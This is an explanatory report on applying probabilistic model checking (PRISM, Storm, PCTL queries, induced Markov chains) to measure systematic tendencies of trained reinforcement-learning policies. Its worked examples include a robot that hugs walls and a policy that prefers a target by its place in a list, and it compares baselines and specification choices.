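# Finding systematic tendencies in reinforcement learning policies with probabilistic model checking

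## What are reinforcement learning policies, Markov chains and probabilistic model checking?

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. The program acts, receives numerical rewards, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of them. For example, an engineer might train a delivery robot by rewarding it each time it reaches its goal. The trained robot might arrive on 95 of 100 runs but always drive close to the wall, where an opening door could hit it. A robot that kept to the middle of the room and arrived just as often would have the same average reward, because the reward depends only on arrivals. Probabilistic model checking uses a mathematical model of the robot and the room to compute how likely the robot is to drive close to the wall.

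### Policies and returns

The textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* calls the learner and decision maker the agent, and everything outside it the environment. At each step the environment is in some state (here, the robot's location), and the agent takes an action and then receives a reward. The return of a run is the discounted sum of its rewards, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state. In current systems it is often a neural network.

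The same policy can produce different runs from the same starting point, because the environment, and sometimes the policy, involves chance. Researchers therefore score a policy by its expected return, which is the average return over all the runs it might produce. *Best Policy Tracking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shortens the term to "policy return".

One average of sums leaves a lot of behaviour open. Hussing, d'Aliberti and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, point out that separately trained policies can behave differently even when their final returns look similar. Their experiments on 18 simulated control tasks give an idea of how much room there is. A change to the training algorithm cut the divergence between separately trained policies by up to two orders of magnitude, while performance stayed competitive. (Returns also varied less after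 the change, so not all of the earlier divergence was between equally good policies.)

### From a decision process to a Markov chain

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a mathematical model of the environment. *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a finite set of states with one initial state, a set of actions, and a transition function. For each state and each action available there, the transition function gives the probabilities of the possible next states. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the robot got there. A modeller can also attach rewards to the actions.

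We can model the robot with four states: in the open, beside the wall, at the goal, and permanently stuck. It starts in the open, where it can choose "side", which heads toward the wall, or "middle", which heads straight across. In every other state it has only one action. The probabilities below are invented, and the reward is 1 for entering the goal and 0 otherwise.

| State | Action | to open | to wall | to goal | to stuck |
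|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| open | side | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| open | middle | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.76 | 0.04 |
| wall | forward | 0.2 | 0 | 0.76 | 0.04 |
| goal | stay | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| stuck | stay | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

If a policy always takes "side" in the open, the row for "middle" drops out and each state keeps exactly one row of probabilities. The result is a Markov chain, a model in which chance alone determines what happens next. This chain is called the policy's induced Markov chain. The policy that always takes "middle" induces a different chain from the same MDP.

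Both of these policies are deterministic: the same state always leads to the same action. A stochastic policy assigns probabilities to the actions instead, and its chain takes a weighted average of the rows. Gross and Spieker (2024), in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies*, write the rule as follows, with π(a | s) for the probability that the policy picks action a in state s:

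P(s → s′) = Σₐ P(s, a, s′) · π(a | s)

If the robot takes "side" nine times in ten and "middle" once in ten, its chance of moving from the open to the wall in one step is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.73. The rule applies only to policies without memory, which choose actions based on the current state alone. Using it also requires listing the states and obtaining the action probabilities in each, which takes considerable work when the policy is a neural network.

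### State labels and PCTL

We use state labels to write questions about the chain. A state label is a named fact that is either true or false of a state. In the room, each label is true of only one state, but in a larger model a label such as "near an obstacle" may be true of thousands.

Specifications combine labels into statements about behaviour over time, and are usually written in probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL). Hansson and Jonsson introduced PCTL in 1994 by adding time limits and probabilities to an older logic, CTL, so that an engineer could require, for example, a 98% chance of service within two seconds of a request. They interpreted the formulas over Markov chains and gave algorithms whose number of arithmetic operations grows polynomially with the size of the chain and the formula.

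PCTL has two kinds of formula. A path formula is true or false of a single run. A state formula is true or false in a state, and can be a label, a combination of state formulas with "and" and "not", or a probability operator wrapped around a path formula. The notation here is that of the model checker PRISM, as PRISM's *The P operator* sets it out:

- `X a` ("next"): a holds in the second state of the run.
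- `a U b` ("until"): b holds at some point, and a holds in every state before that.
- `F a` ("eventually"): a holds at some point. This is the special case `true U a`.
- `G a` ("always"): a holds in every state of the run.
- `F<=k a`, and likewise for `U` and `G`: the same with a time bound, which in a Markov chain of this kind counts steps.

The probability operator puts a bound on the probability that a run satisfies any one of these. `P>=0.9 [ F "goal" ]` is true in a state if runs from that state reach the goal with probability at least 0.9. The result is itself a state formula, so it can be nested inside another. For example, `P>=0.9 [ X P>=0.9 [ F "goal" ] ]` means that, with probability at least 0.9, the next state is one from which the goal is reached with probability at least 0.9.

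Often a yes or no is less useful than the number behind it. The numerical query `P=? [ … ]` returns the probability itself. For the two policies in the room, starting in the open, the answers are these (`!` means "not"):

| Query | Probability that the robot… | Always "side" | Always "middle" |
|---|---|---|---|
| `P=? [ F "goal" ]` | reaches the goal | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| `P=? [ F<=2 "goal" ]` | reaches it within two steps | 0.608 | 0.912 |
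| `P=? [ X "wall" ]` | is beside the wall after one step | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| `P=? [ F "wall" ]` | is ever beside the wall | 1 | 0.111 |
| `P=? [ G !"wall" ]` | is never beside the wall | 0 | 0.889 |
| `P=? [ !"wall" U "goal" ]` | reaches the goal with no visit to the wall first | 0 | 0.844 |

The last two rows can differ because a run can satisfy "always away from the wall" without ever arriving. For the "middle" policy, the difference is 0.044, which is the probability of getting stuck without ever having been near the wall.

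With no discounting, the expected return is the probability of reaching the goal, so both policies score 0.95. With a discount factor of 0.99, "side" scores slightly lower than "middle" (0.933 against 0.948) because its route along the wall takes longer. One cannot tell from these two figures that "side" follows the wall.

### How the checker gets its numbers

Take the first query and the "side" policy. Write a for the probability of reaching the goal from the open, and b for the probability from beside the wall. From the goal it is 1, and from the stuck state it is 0. The chance of success from any other state is the average of the chances from its successors, weighted by how likely each successor is:

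a = 0.2a + 0.8b

b = 0.2a + 0.76 × 1 + 0.04 × 0

The first equation simplifies to a = b. Substituting that into the second gives 0.8a = 0.76, so a = 0.95. For the wall query, if w is the chance of ever being beside the wall, then w = 0.2w + 0.8, so w = 1. Under the "middle" policy, the equation becomes w = 0.1w + 0.1, so w = 1/9.

A probabilistic model checker does this for every state of the chain, with one unknown per state. The stuck state leads only to itself, so its equation would be c = c, which any number satisfies. Before solving, the checker therefore searches the transition graph for states that cannot reach the goal and sets their values to 0. For an until formula, it also sets the values of states that violate the left-hand side to 0, so for `!"wall" U "goal"`, reaching the wall counts as failure.

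Large systems need a method other than schoolbook elimination. A common one is value iteration, which starts with 0 for every unknown state and applies the equations repeatedly. In the room, a rises from 0 through 0.608, 0.7296 and 0.8512 towards 0.95. Each value also answers a time-bounded query. For example, after two rounds, a is the probability of reaching the goal within two steps. Policy iteration is the main alternative for MDPs, but most entrants in tool competitions rely on variants of value iteration, according to *The revised practitioner's guide to MDP model checking algorithms* (Hartmanns, Junges and colleagues, 2026).

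The point at which an iterative method stops can affect its result. A tutorial by Volk and colleagues illustrates this with Orchard, a children's board game in which the players try to pick all the fruit before a raven arrives. At the default precision of one in a million, the best possible chance of winning is 0.6314. When they loosened the precision to 0.1, the same query returned 0.5815. So an "exact" result in this field usually means that the calculation covers every possible run of the model, up to a numerical tolerance, rather than estimating from a sample of runs. The result is still only as accurate as the probabilities in the model.

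PRISM and Storm are the model checkers that appear most often in this report. Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker (2025), in *Probabilistic Model Checking*, count both among the mature general-purpose tools. PRISM is free and open source. Its development began in Birmingham in 1998, and it was first released publicly in 2001 (PRISM, 2024). Version 4.11, released in October 2026, can export the whole Markov chain that a computed policy induces (PRISM, 2026). Storm is also open source and about a decade old, and its large set of Python interfaces makes it easy to call from a machine-learning program. Its latest version, 1.14.0, was released in August 2026 (Storm, 2026). Memory is a practical limit for such tools because most of the techniques need to hold the full model in memory, along with the "gigantic equation systems" described on Storm's website.

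### Checking a policy and computing one

All the numbers so far are for a fixed policy. Without one, an MDP has no single probability of reaching the goal, because the probability depends on the policy. Model checkers therefore consider all policies. `Pmax=?` returns the highest probability that any policy achieves, `Pmin=?` returns the lowest, and a bound such as `P>=0.9` holds on an MDP only if it holds under every policy. The checker can also output a policy that attains the maximum or minimum. Kwiatkowska et al. describe a clear shift in recent years towards using model checkers this way, to construct a controller that satisfies a given specification.

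A policy that is optimal for one query may have tendencies that the query doesn't cover. PRISM's tutorial *Robot navigation* has a robot on a grid of six squares, one of them labelled "hazard". The query `Pmax=? [ F "goal1" ]` computes the highest achievable probability of reaching the square labelled "goal1". The result is 0.5, and the policy that achieves it goes east first, which takes the robot across the hazard with probability 1. Going south first lowers the probability of reaching the goal only to 0.45 and cuts the probability of crossing the hazard to 0.1. The policy that goes east is still the correct result, because the query covers only the goal.

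To find such a habit, one fixes the policy and runs a second query on the Markov chain it induces. The Orchard tutorial computes a policy that maximises the chance of winning, applies it to the MDP, and then checks the probability of collecting all the cherries before the raven arrives, which is 0.7726. The same query on the MDP with its choices open gives 0.9121, the probability for a player who aims only to collect the cherries.

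The two kinds of answer can differ more for a trained policy. Gross and Spieker trained a neural network on a simplified version of the Atari game Freeway, in which a chicken must cross a busy road. The induced chain gave the chicken a 0.7 probability of getting across. The full MDP gave 1.0, so some way of playing always succeeds, but the network had not learned it. Gross and Spieker therefore treat results from the full MDP as bounds, which do not reflect how the trained policy performs.

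The bounds are still useful to compare with the policy's own probability. In the room with the wall, `Pmin=? [ F "wall" ]` returns 0.111 and `Pmax=? [ F "wall" ]` returns 1. Every policy has some chance of reaching the wall, because the robot sometimes drifts there even on the middle route, but a robot that always takes "side" reaches it with the maximum probability of 1.

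## What counts as a systematic tendency of a policy?

A systematic tendency is a regularity in a policy's behaviour across its possible runs, measured against a stated baseline. One run is not enough to show it. In the room from the previous section, the robot that always takes "side" is beside the wall on every run, and the robot that always takes "middle" is beside the wall on about one run in nine. On that one run, the two robots would look the same.

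The induced Markov chain determines how likely each run is. *Bi-Objective Lexicographic Optimization in Markov Decision Processes with Related Objectives* (Busatto-Gaston, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2023) gives the probability that a run begins with a particular sequence of states as the product of the transition probabilities along that sequence. Under "side", the sequence open, wall, goal has probability 0.8 × 0.76 = 0.608. To measure a tendency, we choose a function f that gives each run a number, such as 1 if the robot is ever beside the wall and 0 if it never is, or the number of steps it spends there. The policy's value is the average of f over all its runs, written E_π[f], and the tendency is the difference between this value and a baseline b. We need the baseline because a robot that is near a wall on every run may have a policy that favours walls, or may be in a corridor too narrow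 to avoid them.

### Failures, worst cases and motives

A single crash may be bad luck, so it doesn't show that a robot tends to crash. The "side" robot has a tendency even though it may never crash. Because single runs depend on luck, *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Gross, Betten and Spieker, 2025) compares policies by their whole induced chains.

A worst case is different again. *Verifying Learning-Based Robotic Navigation Systems* (2022) describes a search for any configuration of robot and obstacles in which a trained policy would collide or go round in circles forever. The search found collisions for 752 policies: 260 trained with the algorithm DDQN (every DDQN policy in the study), 256 with Reinforce and 236 with PPO. The only two policies that passed all the checks came from PPO. This kind of result proves that a bad configuration exists, but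 it doesn't say how often the robot would meet one. The paper itself cautions that the PPO policies are more robust to corner cases and do not necessarily perform better. (It also found a preference for turning one way, which is a tendency in the sense used here and comes up in a later section.)

We also can't infer what an agent wants from a tendency alone. Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer an agent's reward from its behaviour, and *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019) explains why this fails without further assumptions. Any behaviour could come from a term in the reward or from a bias in how the agent plans, and even infinite data would not show which. For example, a robot that follows the wall might "value" walls, or it might plan badly around open space.

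Policies that behave identically can also differ internally. Gross, Betten and Spieker trained 100 neural networks to imitate the same optimal taxi driver, each from a different random start. For the task of completing five jobs without running out of fuel, 82 of them had identical induced chains but differed in which inputs most affected their decisions. When the task was extended to seven jobs, one of five such policies still completed it with probability 1, and two had no chance of doing so. A tendency is therefore a property of a policy in a particular environment, and changing the environment can create or remove it.

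### Three baselines

The simplest baseline is the lowest or highest value that any policy could reach, which PRISM computes with `Pmin=?` and `Pmax=?`. Gross (2026), in *COOL-MC*, used it on a policy that plans the maintenance of three bridges over 20 years. Under the trained policy, the probability that some bridge fails is 0.0355. The minimum over all policies is 0, so the failures are avoidable, at least in this model, which uses artificial deterioration rates. But the reward includes repair costs and the minimum does not. A policy that reaches 0 may spend more than the trained one, so the comparison doesn't show whether the trained policy could have prevented the failures at the same cost.

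A narrow corridor shows a worse problem. Suppose every square of the corridor is labelled "near" (near a wall), the goal is at the far end, and a robot that enters the corridor reaches the goal with probability 0.95. If the robot starts inside, `Pmin=? [ F "near" ]` is 1. The trained robot's value is also 1, so we can correctly conclude that it has no avoidable tendency to be near walls. If the robot instead starts in an open bay at the corridor's entrance, where it can also wait, `Pmin` drops to 0, because a robot that waits in the bay forever is never near a wall. Compared with that baseline, the trained robot appears to have an extreme tendency to follow walls, even though it has only gone to its goal.

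The parked robot is a silly comparison, and we can exclude it by considering only policies that do the task equally well. PRISM's *Multi-objective properties* gives the form of the query:

`multi(Pmin=? [ F "near" ], P>=0.95 [ F "goal" ])`

This returns the lowest probability of being near a wall among policies that reach the goal with probability at least 0.95. For the corridor with the bay, that probability is 1, the same as the trained robot's. Replacing `Pmin` with `Pmax` gives the highest probability among the same policies.

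Lowering the threshold from 0.95 to 0.9 reduces the minimum to 0.947, because a robot could then stay in the bay about one time in twenty and still meet the requirement. A natural choice of threshold is the trained policy's own success probability. If no threshold is obviously right, one can compute the whole trade-off curve. *Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy* (2021) shows one for a mobile robot, with collision avoidance, reaching the target and energy use as the three objectives. PRISM computes the values only from a single initial state. These queries also don't support rewards on states, so a count of steps near the wall has to be attached to the robot's moves.

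Equally successful policies can differ greatly. Busatto-Gaston and colleagues give an example from Frozen Lake, a game in which a robot crosses slippery ice to a target while avoiding holes. When the robot tries to move right, it succeeds with probability 0.8 and slides up or down with probability 0.1 each. Storm returned a policy that had the highest possible chance of reaching the target but took 345 steps on average, while other policies with the same chance took 34. This can happen because wandering at random on stretches without holes doesn't lower the chance of success.

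To find the faster policies, Busatto-Gaston and colleagues first computed the best success probability from every state and deleted each action that lowers it. They then minimised the average number of steps using the remaining actions, counting only runs that reach the target, since a robot that falls into a hole never reaches it. Compared with the baseline of 34 steps, an average of 345 shows a clear tendency to take longer than necessary.

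The last baseline is the value for another trained policy. It is often the easiest to get and the natural choice for checking whether retraining changed anything. But it can't show whether either policy's behaviour is avoidable. Two robots that follow the wall of a wide hall will each score 1, as will two robots in the corridor.

The table applies all three baselines to the probability of ever being near a wall.

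| Setting | Policy under study | Any policy | Equally successful policies | Another policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Room, always "side" | 1 | 0.111 to 1 | 0.111 to 1 | 0.111 (always "middle") |
| Corridor with a bay | 1 | 0 to 1 | 1 | 1 |

Restricting the comparison to equally successful policies excludes nothing in the room, where every policy reaches the goal with probability 0.95, but it excludes every alternative in the corridor. Of the three, the range among equally successful policies is usually preferable, provided there is a model small enough for computing it.

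### Where tendencies come from

The most familiar source of systematic tendencies is the reward. In Gross's bridge model, the agent earns up to 1 for each year that no bridge fails, minus a penalty for repairs. It earns the same whether a bridge is in poor or excellent condition. Under the trained policy, at least one bridge falls into poor condition with probability 0.36, although this never happens under some other policies.

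A penalty per step favours short paths, and the shortest path may be dangerous. In the textbook cliff-walking example on Drake University's site, a robot crosses a grid beside a cliff, with a reward of −1 per step and −100 for falling. The Q-learning algorithm learns the path right along the edge, which is optimal for a robot that never slips. With the same rewards, the related algorithm Sarsa learns the opposite tendency, a longer path further from the edge, because it accounts for the random actions the robot takes one time in ten while learning.

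Discounting, like a step penalty, makes a late arrival worth less, but it also shrinks the value of the goal itself. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) includes a cliff example with +20 for the goal, −10 for a fall and a small penalty for each step, in which the robot's moves go astray one time in ten. The best policy keeps away from the edge when the discount factor is small and takes the risk when it is large. At a discount factor of 0.5, for example, a reward of 20 that is ten steps away is worth about 0.02 now, while a fall on the next move subtracts the full 10.

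A tendency sometimes comes from the layout. A Frozen Lake robot may have to walk beside a hole because there is no other way to the target, and comparing its policy with equally successful ones accounts for this. Incomplete training can also be the source. Gross and Spieker's Freeway network, for example, had not learned the way of playing that always succeeds. The two remaining sources, the encoding of observations and the random seed, are harder to spot because neither appears in the reward or on the map. A 2026 robot study involves both.

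### A preference for the second target on the list

Wang, Sebastián and colleagues (2026), in *From Vision to Decision*, trained a neural network to steer a robot to any one of two or three targets. The network's input listed the robot's position and velocity, followed by the relative position of each target. The reward was 1 on reaching a target and otherwise minus the distance to the nearest one, so the best policy heads for the nearest target regardless of the order in which the targets are listed.

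To test this, they took copies of the network at successive points in training, ran each from 200 random starting positions, and recorded three measures:

- M1 is the share of runs in which the robot went to the target that was closest at the start.
- M2 is how often the closest target was first, second or third on the list.
- M3 is how often the target that the robot approached first was first, second or third on the list.

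An unbiased policy would have an M1 of 1. M2 is the baseline for M3. If the closest target is equally likely to be at any position on the list, the robot should choose each position equally often. Instead, the robot went for whichever target came second on the list, and training never corrected this. Wang and colleagues think the favoured position depends only on the network's random initial weights, so another seed might have produced a robot that preferred the first or third target.

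The robot could cross the arena in about a dozen steps, so a detour to the wrong target presumably added few steps. Limiting its speed to 0.3 metres per second partly removed the bias after 2 million training steps. Shuffling the order of the targets at every step worked much better, because a target's position on the list then carried no information, but M1 still did not reach 1.

The preference was clearest when the targets were about equally far away. Wang and colleagues ran the policy they had selected 20 times in each of several layouts, with small random disturbances to the robot's position. The policy kept favouring one target, which depended on the order of the list. They conjecture that training can't make the weights perfectly symmetrical, so small imbalances determine the choice when the distances are similar.

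All of this analysis uses statistics on runs, not model checking. A share estimated from 200 runs has a margin of error of up to about 7 percentage points at 95% confidence, which is small enough to detect a strong preference like this one but could hide a slight one. A model checker would avoid this sampling error, but it would need a finite model of the arena.

### One trained policy or a training method?

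"This robot prefers the second target" and "this way of training produces robots that prefer a target by its position" are different claims. For the second claim, the policy itself is random. Hussing and colleagues write π ∼ 𝒜 for a policy that comes out of one execution of a training algorithm 𝒜. In that notation, the average tendency of the method is

E_{π∼𝒜}[ E_π[f] ]

A model checker can compute the inner average exactly, because it is over the runs of one policy. In practice, one has to estimate the outer average, which is over policies, by training many of them. Gross's 0.0355 is an exact result for one policy from one seed, so it is weak evidence of what PPO would produce on the same bridges with another seed.

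Hussing and colleagues used a standard method three times to train a simulated cheetah to run. One policy began with a small hop, another walked first, and the third started with a medium hop and then made a larger jump.

The outer average can also mislead. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026) reports results for 50 seeds of each method on a simulated gene-therapy task. With one version of Q-learning, the returns fell into a tight low cluster and a broad spread of higher values, so the mean described neither group well. At the end of training, 16 of the 50 policies completed a key step of the treatment at most 15% of the time. At a rate of 16 in 50, someone who trained only three policies would have a 31% chance of seeing no policy like this.

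This matters most when someone tries to fix a tendency by changing the reward. *Why2Speak* (2026) compares two rewards, with three seeds each, on a behavioural score called the dependence gap. The scores were +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110 under the first reward, and +0.080, +0.110 and +0.063 under the second. The averages differ by about 0.06, but the scores under the first reward span 0.18. With one seed per reward, either reward could have scored higher.

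Even if every policy from a handful of seeds behaves the same way, other policies that the method produces may not. If ten policies from ten seeds all follow the wall, the 95% lower confidence bound on the share of the method's policies that do so is only 74%.

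## Which specifications express a tendency such as keeping close to obstacles?

To measure how much a robot keeps close to obstacles, we need a label for the states that count as close and a formula that turns the label into a number. Several formulas look reasonable, but two of them can lead to conflicting conclusions about the same policy.

### The label "near"

If each state records the distance d from the robot to the nearest obstacle, one line of PRISM's modelling language defines the label:

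`label "near" = d <= t;`

Here t is a threshold that the modeller chooses, such as 0.5 metres.

Many models store only the robot's position, so the label needs a formula for the distance to an obstacle. A robot model on PRISM's website has a 10 by 10 grid and lists 16 obstacle cells by row r and column c. For the obstacle in row 6, column 2, the condition `max(r-6, 6-r) <= 1 & max(c-2, 2-c) <= 1` is true in that cell and the eight cells around it. Joining one such condition for each of the 16 obstacle cells with "or" gives the label "within one cell of an obstacle", which covers 71 of the 100 cells. With a threshold of two cells, the label covers 92.

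The goal in that model is in a corner, which the robot can enter only through an obstacle cell, which it can cross with a penalty, or through a cell that touches two obstacles. With the one-cell threshold, every policy that reaches the goal therefore takes the robot near an obstacle first, as in the narrow corridor of the previous section.

In some models the states are just numbers. *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (2026) is about one of these, a model of intensive-care treatment. The paper describes how COOL-MC, a tool that connects trained policies to Storm, looks up the observation behind each number and applies labelling rules that the user writes, so the user doesn't have to label hundreds of states by hand.

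### A robot with two routes

Suppose a robot can reach its goal by a short route of 4 moves beside an obstacle or by a clear route of 6 moves. Each move on the short route has a 0.01 chance of a crash, which ends the run. The clear route has no crashes. The reward is +10 at the goal, −1 per move and −20 for a crash, with no discounting.

The model starts in a state where the robot picks a route. Picking takes one step of the model but is not a move. The robot is then on the first square of its route, and it moves from square to square until it reaches the goal or crashes. The four squares of the short route count as near because they are 0.5 metres from the obstacle, which is exactly the threshold. The crash state is also near, because a crashed robot is at distance 0. No other state is near. The label "end" is true at the goal and in the crash state.

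The short route succeeds with probability 0.99⁴ = 0.9606 and crashes with probability 0.0394. Its expected number of moves is 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + 0.99³ = 3.94, which is below 4 because a crash ends the run early.

PRISM computes expected totals like this with its R operator. The modeller attaches numbers to states or moves, and `R=?` returns the expected sum along a run. PRISM calls these numbers rewards, but they can count anything and need not match the reward used in training. In this example, a structure called "moves" puts a 1 on every square of either route, and one called "near" puts a 1 on every near state. As PRISM's *Reward-based properties* explains, the numbers must not be negative for sums of this kind, so the robot's return has to come from three queries:

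`10 * P=? [ F "goal" ] - R{"moves"}=? [ F "end" ] - 20 * P=? [ F "crash" ]`

This is 9.606 − 3.940 − 0.788 = 4.88 for the short route and 10 − 6 = 4 for the clear route, so the best policy takes the short route.

A designer might add the specification `P<=0.05 [ F "crash" ]` to limit crashes. The short route passes, with a crash probability of 0.0394. It would fail the stricter limit of 0.01 that *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (Gross, 2026) uses as an example for a robot. Computing the crash probability once is enough to check any limit of this form. But no crash limit measures closeness to obstacles directly. The short route would fail the 0.05 limit only if each move had a crash chance above about 0.013.

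The next table gives the main queries about closeness, with the answers for both routes.

| Query | Plain reading | Short route | Clear route |
|---|---|---|---|
| `P=? [ F "near" ]` | Probability of ever being near | 1 | 0 |
| `P=? [ F<=1 "near" ]` | Probability of being near within one step (any other k works the same way) | 1 | 0 |
| `P=? [ !"near" U "goal" ]` | Probability of reaching the goal without being near on the way | 0 | 1 |
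| `R{"near"}=? [ F "end" ]` | Expected number of steps near before the run ends | 3.94 | 0 |
| `S=? [ "near" ]` | Long-run share of time near | 0.039 | 0 |
| `P=? [ F<=4 !"near" ]`, from the first near square | Probability of leaving within four steps once near | 0.961 | never near |

All of the short route's expected 3.94 moves are beside the obstacle. The baseline is the minimum expected number of such moves when the MDP leaves the choice of route open, `R{"near"}min=? [ F "end" ]`, which is 0. The clear route also reaches the goal more often, so a policy can avoid moving beside the obstacle without succeeding less often. But the clear route's return is 0.88 lower, so more training on this reward won't remove the tendency (a later section covers changing the reward).

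Roboticists have long used the formula in the third row. *Negotiating the Probabilistic Satisfaction of Temporal Logic Motion Specifications* (2013) uses the same form to compute the highest probability that a robot avoids three kinds of region until it reaches a pick-up point. For other tasks, *Specification Patterns for Robotic Missions* (2019) catalogues 22 templates in two logics without probabilities, CTL and linear temporal logic (LTL). PRISM accepts LTL formulas inside its P operator, so the LTL templates can be starting points for probability queries.

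### Counts that come out infinite

The most natural specification, `R{"near"}=? [ F "goal" ]`, counts steps near the obstacle until the robot reaches the goal, but it returns infinity for the short route. PRISM defines the expected total up to a target as infinite whenever the run might miss the target, and this robot misses it with probability 0.0394. PRISM's FAQ describes this as a design choice. If the total measures time, for example, a run that never reaches the target takes infinite time.

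The solution is to count up to "goal or crash", which is what the label "end" is for. *An Abstraction-based Method to Check Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement-Learning Behaviors (Extended Version)* (El Mqirmi, Belardinelli and León, 2021) does this for a team of robots that collect flags in a building with cameras. A robot's run ends when it reaches the goal area or a camera catches it, so the requirement that the team collect an expected reward of at least 7 counts up to an "end" label instead of the goal.

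Leaving out the target doesn't help, because the query `R{"near"}=? [ C ]` adds up rewards over the whole infinite run, and a crashed robot stays near the obstacle forever, adding 1 at every step. In the PRISM forum thread *Rewards & Properties Expressions*, Sarwar (2024) reported the same problem when counting a vehicle's lane changes, saying that the total always came out as infinity. Dave Parker replied that the query was fine. Such a total is finite only if runs eventually stay in states that add nothing.

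With "end" as the target, the crash state adds nothing to the total either, because PRISM leaves out the target state's reward. If the robot might stand still forever, it isn't certain to reach even "end", and the total is infinite again. A count over a fixed number of steps, such as `R{"near"}=? [ C<=100 ]`, is always finite, but it includes steps spent in the crash state, so that state's reward of 1 has to be removed.

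Even a finite count can mislead, because on its own it can make a more dangerous robot look better. If the chance of a crash on each move were 0.5 instead of 0.01, the expected number of steps near obstacles would drop from 3.94 to 1.875, because most runs would end almost at once. It is safer to report the crash probability next to the count, or to divide the count by the expected number of moves.

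### Shares and ratios

In the table, the long-run share for the short route is 0.039, although the robot is near the obstacle on every move. The long-run share depends only on where the robot ends up, either at the goal or crashed beside the obstacle, so it equals the probability of a crash. If the label excluded the crash state, the share would be 0.

A long-run share suits a policy that runs indefinitely. We can make the two-route robot do so by sending it from "end" back to the start. Each round then takes 5.94 steps on average: one to pick a route, 3.94 moves and one in the end state. If we leave out the crash state, the share of time near is 3.94 / 5.94 = 0.66. PRISM's S operator expresses this share, but according to *The S Operator* it works only on models without choices, so it can't find the minimum over all policies. In Storm, the same share is `LRA=? [ "near" ]`. According to Storm's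 *Properties*, Storm can also minimise a long-run average reward over policies.

For runs that end, the share of moves made near the obstacle takes two queries:

`R{"near"}=? [ F "end" ] / R{"moves"}=? [ F "end" ]`

The answer is 1 for the short route and 0 for the clear one. This is a ratio of two averages, so long runs count for more than they would in an average of each run's own share. Suppose half of a robot's runs last 2 moves, both near an obstacle, and the other half last 10 moves, none near one. The runs average 1 near move out of 6 moves, so the ratio is 1/6, while the average share per run is 1/2.

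Conditional probabilities are also ratios. Gross trained a policy to order blood platelets for a regional blood bank and asked how often the stock runs out without warning. The probability of running out within 200 steps was 0.029. The probability of running out before the stock had ever been at a low but non-zero level (below 5 units) was 0.015, from this query:

`P=? [ tinv>=5 U<=200 "empty" ]`

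Here `tinv` is the total stock. About half of the stockouts (0.015 / 0.029) came in a single jump from a level that looked safe. Storm can also compute some conditional probabilities in one query. For example, `P=? [ F "crash" || F "near" ]` is the probability of a crash given that the robot is near an obstacle at some point.

When the policy is not fixed, dividing the minimum number of near moves by the maximum number of moves overall can give a share that no policy has, because the two values may come from different policies.

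### "Whenever near, leave soon"

A designer may accept that the robot sometimes passes an obstacle but want it to move away quickly. The requirement "whenever near, leave within 3 steps" applies to every visit, while `F<=3 !"near"` checks only the first 3 steps of a run. In PCTL, each temporal operator needs its own probability operator, so the requirement becomes a nested formula (`=>` means "implies"):

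`P>=1 [ G ("near" => P>=0.9 [ F<=3 !"near" ]) ]`

The formula holds if, from every near state the robot can reach, the probability of leaving within 3 steps is at least 0.9. The short route fails because the goal is 4 moves from the first near square. Changing 3 to 4 raises that square's probability to 0.961, but the formula still fails because the crash state is near and the robot never leaves it. Replacing `"near"` on the left with `("near" & !"crash")` makes the formula true. An equivalent formula is `filter(forall, P>=0.9 [ F<=4 !"near" ], "near" & !"crash")`, which checks the inner formula in every reachable near state except the crash state.

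LTL puts the whole requirement inside one probability operator:

`P=? [ G ("near" => F<=3 !"near") ]`

This is the probability that a run satisfies the rule on every visit, and it can be much lower than the 0.9 in the nested formula. Suppose a robot approaches obstacles ten times during a run and each time has a 0.9 chance of leaving on the next step. With a limit of one step, the nested formula is true, but the probability that all ten visits are that short is 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. The nested formula suits a designer who wants the robot to have a high probability of leaving in time from every position, while the LTL formula is better for checking whether a whole run has no long visits.

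A user's post on the PRISM forum, *Question about time-bounded operators*, reports that PRISM accepted a nested formula of this kind but rejected one that combined two time-bounded operators inside a single probability operator. The error message was "Time-bounded operators not supported in LTL". Rewriting the time bounds as chains of "next" operators avoided the error. For the rule above, `F<=3 !"near"` becomes `((X !"near") | (X X !"near") | (X X X !"near"))`. We can leave out the case of zero steps because the robot is near when the rule applies.

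### How the verdict depends on the distance threshold

Until now, the clear route has counted as far from the obstacle. Suppose its first and last squares are 1 metre from the obstacle, its four middle squares are 2 metres away, and the goal is further still. The expected number of steps near the obstacle then depends on the threshold as follows.

| Threshold | Short route | Clear route | Lowest possible | Short route above the lowest |
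|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 m | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 m | 3.94 | 0 | 0 | 3.94 |
| 1 m | 3.94 | 2 | 2 | 1.94 |
| 2 m | 3.94 | 6 | 3.94 | 0 |

The robots' behaviour stays the same, but the result depends on the distance chosen. At 0.25 metres, neither robot seems to have a tendency. At 0.5 metres, the short-route robot has the strongest tendency possible, but at 2 metres it has the lowest count that any policy can achieve, and the clear-route robot spends too long near obstacles instead.

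The probability of ever coming within 1 metre of an obstacle is 1 for both routes, so only the count distinguishes them. At 0.25 metres, that probability is 0.0394 for the short route, because a crashed robot is at distance 0.

A threshold with a physical meaning is easier to justify. For example, if an opening door might hit the robot, the threshold should be the width of the door. If there is no such distance, one can leave the threshold t undefined in the model file and have PRISM repeat the query over a range of values. A tendency that appears only within a narrow range of thresholds is weak evidence of a problem.

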